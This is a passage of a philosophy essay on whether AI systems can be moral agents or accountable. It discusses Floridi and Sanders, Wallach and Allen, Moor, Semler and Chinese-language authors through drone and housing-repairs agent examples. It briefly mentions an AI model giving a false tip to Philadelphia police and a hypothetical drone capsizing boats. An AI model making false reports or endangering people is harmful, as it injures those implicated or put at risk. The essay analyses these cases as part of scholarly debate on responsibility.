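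Tying blame too closely to explanation also creates a difficulty. Suppose an engineer later finds a short mechanical explanation of everything the drone does. List could say that we had been wrong about the drone, since List treats a good explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in. That is a reasonable answer about free will, but it would still be strange for the drone's guilt to depend on how well people could debug it. One would expect blame to depend on something in the relation between the drone and the people in the water.

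Nan Xing (2021), in *人工智能体有自由意志吗* ("Do artificial agents have free will?"), offers an account of that relation. Nan develops a notion of practical freedom from the "reactive attitudes", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson's term for responses such as resentment and gratitude. (The Marxist paper uses the same Chinese phrase, 实践自由, but there the practice is material production.) Artificial agents can meet two of Nan's conditions, unpredictable behaviour and goals that may conflict. They have severe difficulty meeting the crucial one, that both sides accept the expectations and demands people make of one another.

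The requirement of unpredictability is doubtful. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink, so friends can predict the choice, but it is surely still free. The condition about shared demands is much better, because it fits what people do when they blame someone. Someone who resents a friend for breaking a promise is holding the friend to a demand that both recognise, and nobody shares such a demand with the drone.

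Ho Tsung-Hsing (2020) draws a practical conclusion from a similar thought in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* ("Rethinking moral anthropomorphism about robots"). Ho rejects the view that a robot which behaves as well as a person is a moral agent under the same moral rules. Robots lack personhood and cannot take part in relations between persons, so Ho would restrict their paternalistic acts more strictly than ours. If a friend hides your cigarettes, you can take it as an act of friendship or argue about it, but on Ho's view you have no such relationship to appeal to when a household robot hides them.

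The difficulty Nan raises may not be permanent. Suppose the drone stops making low passes because the coastguard lowers its score after each capsizing. It has changed its behaviour without accepting any demand. Now suppose it stops because someone explains that the people in the dinghy might have drowned, later refuses an order to resume, and objects when another drone swamps a boat. List would have good grounds to say that it chose, and it would be harder to deny that the drone meets Nan's condition. Liu would still ask whether it felt anything for the people in the water.

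## Accounts that do not require a mind: Floridi, Wallach and Allen

Some philosophers would set aside Liu's question about feeling, because they think a machine can be a moral agent of some kind without feeling or intending anything. The best-known accounts are by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, and by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen.

Yan names none of the four in her 2018 and 2019 abstracts, so it is unclear whether they are among the "foreign scholars" she mentions in the 2019 abstract, or whether she agrees with them. The comparison below between their views and hers is a reconstruction.

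### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features an observer tracks, each with a range of possible values. A car's owner might track where it is parked and whether the alarm is on, while a mechanic tracks the state of the engine. Both descriptions can be correct even though they cover different features.

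At a given level, a system has a state, which consists of the current values of its observables, and rules that take it from one state to the next. An agent must meet three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can also change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Autonomy in this sense is much less than most moral philosophers mean by the word, since even a swinging pendulum has it.

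Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014) illustrates the criteria with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the right box and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

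Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees that it is interactive and autonomous, but cannot tell whether it learns. Over a whole tournament its play improves, so at that level Menace is also adaptive and counts as an agent. But someone who looks inside the boxes finds that Menace always follows the same rule, which is to draw a bead at random. Only the number of beads has changed, and the beads are part of Menace's state, so at this third level it is not an agent.

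### A thermostat and an AI agent

An ordinary thermostat is interactive, because it turns the heating on when the room cools. But it is not an agent, because it is neither autonomous (it changes only when the temperature does) nor adaptive (its rule stays the same).

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, also deny that a thermostat is an agent, but they classify it as adaptable. That seems too generous, because a thermostat that turns on at 18 degrees is following its rule. It would adapt in Floridi's sense if it learned that the family comes home late on Thursdays and started heating the house later on those days.

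A hypothetical AI agent, built on a language model, handles repairs for a housing association. It reads tenants' messages and books plumbers, so it is interactive. Overnight, with no new message, it moves a leak ahead of a broken doorbell in the queue, so it is autonomous. When a plumber misses two appointments, it writes itself a note and stops booking him. To the housing officer who works with it, it is therefore also adaptive, and so an agent.

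An engineer might disagree. If the language model's internal settings stay fixed while it works, only the text it works from changes, including its own notes. If those notes count as part of its state, the model has followed the same rule throughout, as Menace has when we look inside its boxes.

Floridi thinks the user's level is the right one for software whose code users cannot see. Oddly, this means a program might stop being a moral agent when its makers publish the code, even though a tenant with no heating would have the same complaint either way.

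Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri likewise object to making moral agency depend on the level we choose. Floridi answers that we can compare levels, since some are more informative or explain more than others. That seems right, but which level is best depends on what we want to know. If we want to know whether to blame the repairs agent, a description that leaves out everything relevant to blame is a poor one.

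### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. The repairs agent qualifies because it can leave an elderly tenant without heating in January.

Floridi asks us to imagine watching two carers in a hospital, one human and one a machine, through a security camera. Both respond to their patients, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. One kills a patient and the other cures one. If we cannot tell which carer is the machine, Floridi argues, we should accept that both are moral agents. But a wax apple is not food just because we cannot tell it from a real one in a photograph, and the camera may likewise have missed the difference that matters.

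Floridi and Sanders then define moral goodness by a threshold. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the observables at the chosen level, f a function that turns their values into a score, and t the highest score that people will tolerate. The agent is morally good at that level if, at all times,

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ t

For an email filter, the score could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the repairs agent, it could be the longest time that any tenant has gone without heating, with a tolerance of 24 hours. Because one violation is enough, a single wait of 25 hours would make the agent evil, which is a strange use of the word. The people who choose the tolerance do the moral thinking, and the agent need not know that there is a threshold or why it matters.

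None of this makes the machine blameworthy. For Floridi, an agent is accountable for a good or an evil if it is the source, but it is responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. His example of accountability without responsibility is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing either. Because Floridi and Sanders claim only that machines can be accountable, they can sidestep most of the dispute about intentions and free will.

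Floridi suggests modifying a machine that does evil, disconnecting it, or deleting it without a backup. He compares re-engineering a machine to building higher banks beside a river that might flood, which nobody thinks of as punishing the river.

The comparison makes it hard to see why we should call the machine accountable. When we hold people accountable, we normally ask them to account for what they did, perhaps by explaining it, justifying it or apologising. If the machine cannot do this, tracing the harm to it looks like merely locating a fault, as when a mechanic traces a crash to a worn brake cable.

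Floridi replies that this assumes all moral evaluation is about responsibility. Parents tell a toddler that biting is wrong long before the toddler is responsible for it. Toddlers will one day be responsible, so he adds the example of rescue dogs, which save lives and receive praise even though the search is only a game to them. We can identify a source of good or evil, and try to improve it, without deciding whether it deserves praise or blame. Floridi also thinks this would make people less inclined to insist on blaming a human being.

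Floridi is right that we evaluate more things than we blame. The repairs agent also differs from a brake cable, because correcting it may require someone to find out what it has learned and give it better instructions. But the dog is a doubtful example of a moral agent. If finding a lost walker is only a game to it, "good dog" is mainly a way of getting it to play again. Floridi could keep most of what is useful in his idea by dropping the word "accountable" and calling the machine a source of good or evil. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), Moor makes a similar proposal in more modest terms, saying that we could hold a robot "causally responsible" and then fix it.

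Language models complicate the objection, because they can answer when a tenant asks why her repair was late. The agent might write that it had prioritized a burst pipe. That would be a real account, rather than an apology composed to suit the complaint, only if the burst pipe was why it delayed her repair and a good reply from her could change what it does next.

### Functional morality

Wallach and Allen focus more on whether a machine can take moral considerations into account. In the abstract of *Moral Machines* (2009), they describe the software then controlling autonomous systems as "ethically blind". They meant that it made decisions without explicit moral reasoning, and they wanted engineers to change this.

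Wallach and Allen place machines along two axes: sensitivity to moral considerations, and autonomy, which is roughly how far a machine operates without direct human control. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has no autonomy but has a little sensitivity, because its designers had children's safety in mind. They call this operational morality, in which the values are entirely those of the people who design and use the device.

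Functional morality is further along, and here the machine itself has some "capacity for assessing and responding to moral challenges". A machine can have considerable autonomy but little moral sensitivity, like an autopilot, or the reverse, like a program that teaches medical ethics. Full moral agency, the kind adults have, requires a high degree of both.

The repairs agent has operational morality if its programmers have barred it from cancelling reports of gas leaks. It moves towards functional morality if it notices that a tenant has mentioned a newborn baby, treats this as a reason to send someone sooner, and can weigh it against a neighbour's need for a working stairlift, whether or not it cares about the baby.

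In Moor's classification, even a digital watch is an "ethical impact agent" if it gets its owner to appointments on time. A cash machine designed to pay out the right amount is an "implicit ethical agent". An "explicit ethical agent" can identify ethical information and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. For Floridi and Sanders, an email filter could be a moral agent without having anything close to these abilities.

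Moor thought in 2009 that sophisticated explicit agents belonged to the future. He suggested testing for them by asking a robot to justify its decisions and judging whether its reasons were as persuasive as those of a good human decision-maker. Current language models can take this test on a wide range of everyday cases. Passing it would show that a machine is competent at making moral decisions in those areas, which is what Moor wanted to measure, but would not settle whether the machine is responsible for them.

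How a machine might acquire such competence was disputed from the start. In a 2010 interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Allen recalls first asking whether a computer could compute an ethical theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. Replying to Allen in *The Future of Moral Machines*, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy thought this kind of approach was misconceived. He argued that no general criteria determine whether someone has been negligent, yet competent people can tell case by case. He suggested that neural networks might learn from cases as children do.

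Allen agreed that ethical principles are less general than their defenders claim, and treated them as rules of thumb. But he saw no reason to give up on a more limited goal than full moral agency. Language models partly support Dancy's suggestion, since they learn largely from examples. Functional morality is compatible with this because it concerns what a machine can do, however it learned to do it.

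### Where the disagreement with Yan is real

One can consistently hold that the repairs agent has functional morality and that only people are responsible for what it does. Wallach and Allen's term describes the machine's abilities, and robot ethics, as Yan defines it, is about human responsibility. Yan and Ma want society to regulate the designers of intelligent machines, and such rules might well require some machines to have functional morality, just as car regulations require brakes. Whether to call such a machine a "moral agent" would then be largely a question of wording. Yang does call social robots moral agents, but distinguishes three types of moral agent, so a robot need not be one in the same sense as a person.

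Floridi and Sanders's distinction also makes the weaker reading of Yan's machine ethics more specific. The machine would be the source of the conduct that machine ethics evaluates, while people would remain responsible in the full sense.

Floridi and those who keep responsibility with people disagree about what to do when nobody can find a person at fault. Floridi thinks it is outdated to assume that we always can. Besides the problem of many hands, he points to components of uncertain origin and programs that interact in ways nobody foresees. He hopes that recognising machines as accountable will let us stop searching for a responsible individual. Someone who keeps responsibility with people has reason to go on searching, or at least to decide who must put things right. In the case of Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, investigators who stopped at the model would have missed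 the gap in its instructions.

Floridi does not entirely excuse the designers of artificial agents, since he also wants them to follow an ethics of "creative stewardship". But his three criteria cannot determine how far their responsibility extends. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Even if we know that a program is adaptive, and so can change its rules, we still do not know whether the designer should have expected the change or monitored the program more closely.

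Functional morality also becomes more contentious when philosophers use it to decide what people owe to machines. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, makes it the threshold for having any moral obligation to a machine. Someone can credit the repairs agent with functional morality without accepting this threshold, since infants lack functional morality but are still moral patients.

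### Acting wrongly without being responsible

In their 2026 paper, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri defend the older view that moral agency requires mental states. A hiring program can reject someone unjustly, they argue, but it only processes data and does not understand justice. They distinguish behaviour, which needs only a cause, from action, which we can also explain by the agent's reasons. For example, we might say that someone drank a glass of milk because she was thirsty. On their view, the program behaves but does not act, so it can have a moral role without being a moral agent.

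Much of this is compatible with Floridi's account. Both sides can call the program a source of injustice, and neither blames it. They disagree about whether it has done something wrong or has only caused something bad to happen.

In the Oxford thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) separates this question from blame. Suppose Tommy destroys Marvin's house. Whether Tommy has done wrong depends partly on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler calls beings whose actions can be wrong "deontic moral agents", and those we can also hold responsible "responsible moral agents". Unlike Floridi and Sanders, Semler requires moral agents to be capable of intentional action, which takes mental states. Semler does not require consciousness, so a machine could in principle qualify.

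Semler argues that existing language models do not qualify, because they lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. The thesis dates from January 2025, and the point about competence is less secure now that models are much more capable. The point about mental states may not depend on capability, but it conflicts with List's account of belief and desire.

A machine that was a deontic but not a responsible moral agent would be a harder case for Yan than one with functional morality. It could do wrong when no human had, and nobody would be to blame. Semler accepts that there can be such genuine responsibility gaps. Anyone who compensated the victim would be making up for a wrong they had not done.

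Semler, though, is in one way stricter than Yan and Ma about present systems. Semler thinks it wrong to delegate moral decisions to them even when their outputs are reliable, because this replaces a moral action with mere behaviour. Suppose two families are freezing, only one engineer is available, and the housing officer lets the repairs agent choose which family to help first. The officer has acted by delegating the choice, and both families probably care more about getting warm than about who did the reasoning. But the family that has to wait could fairly complain that nobody had considered their case.
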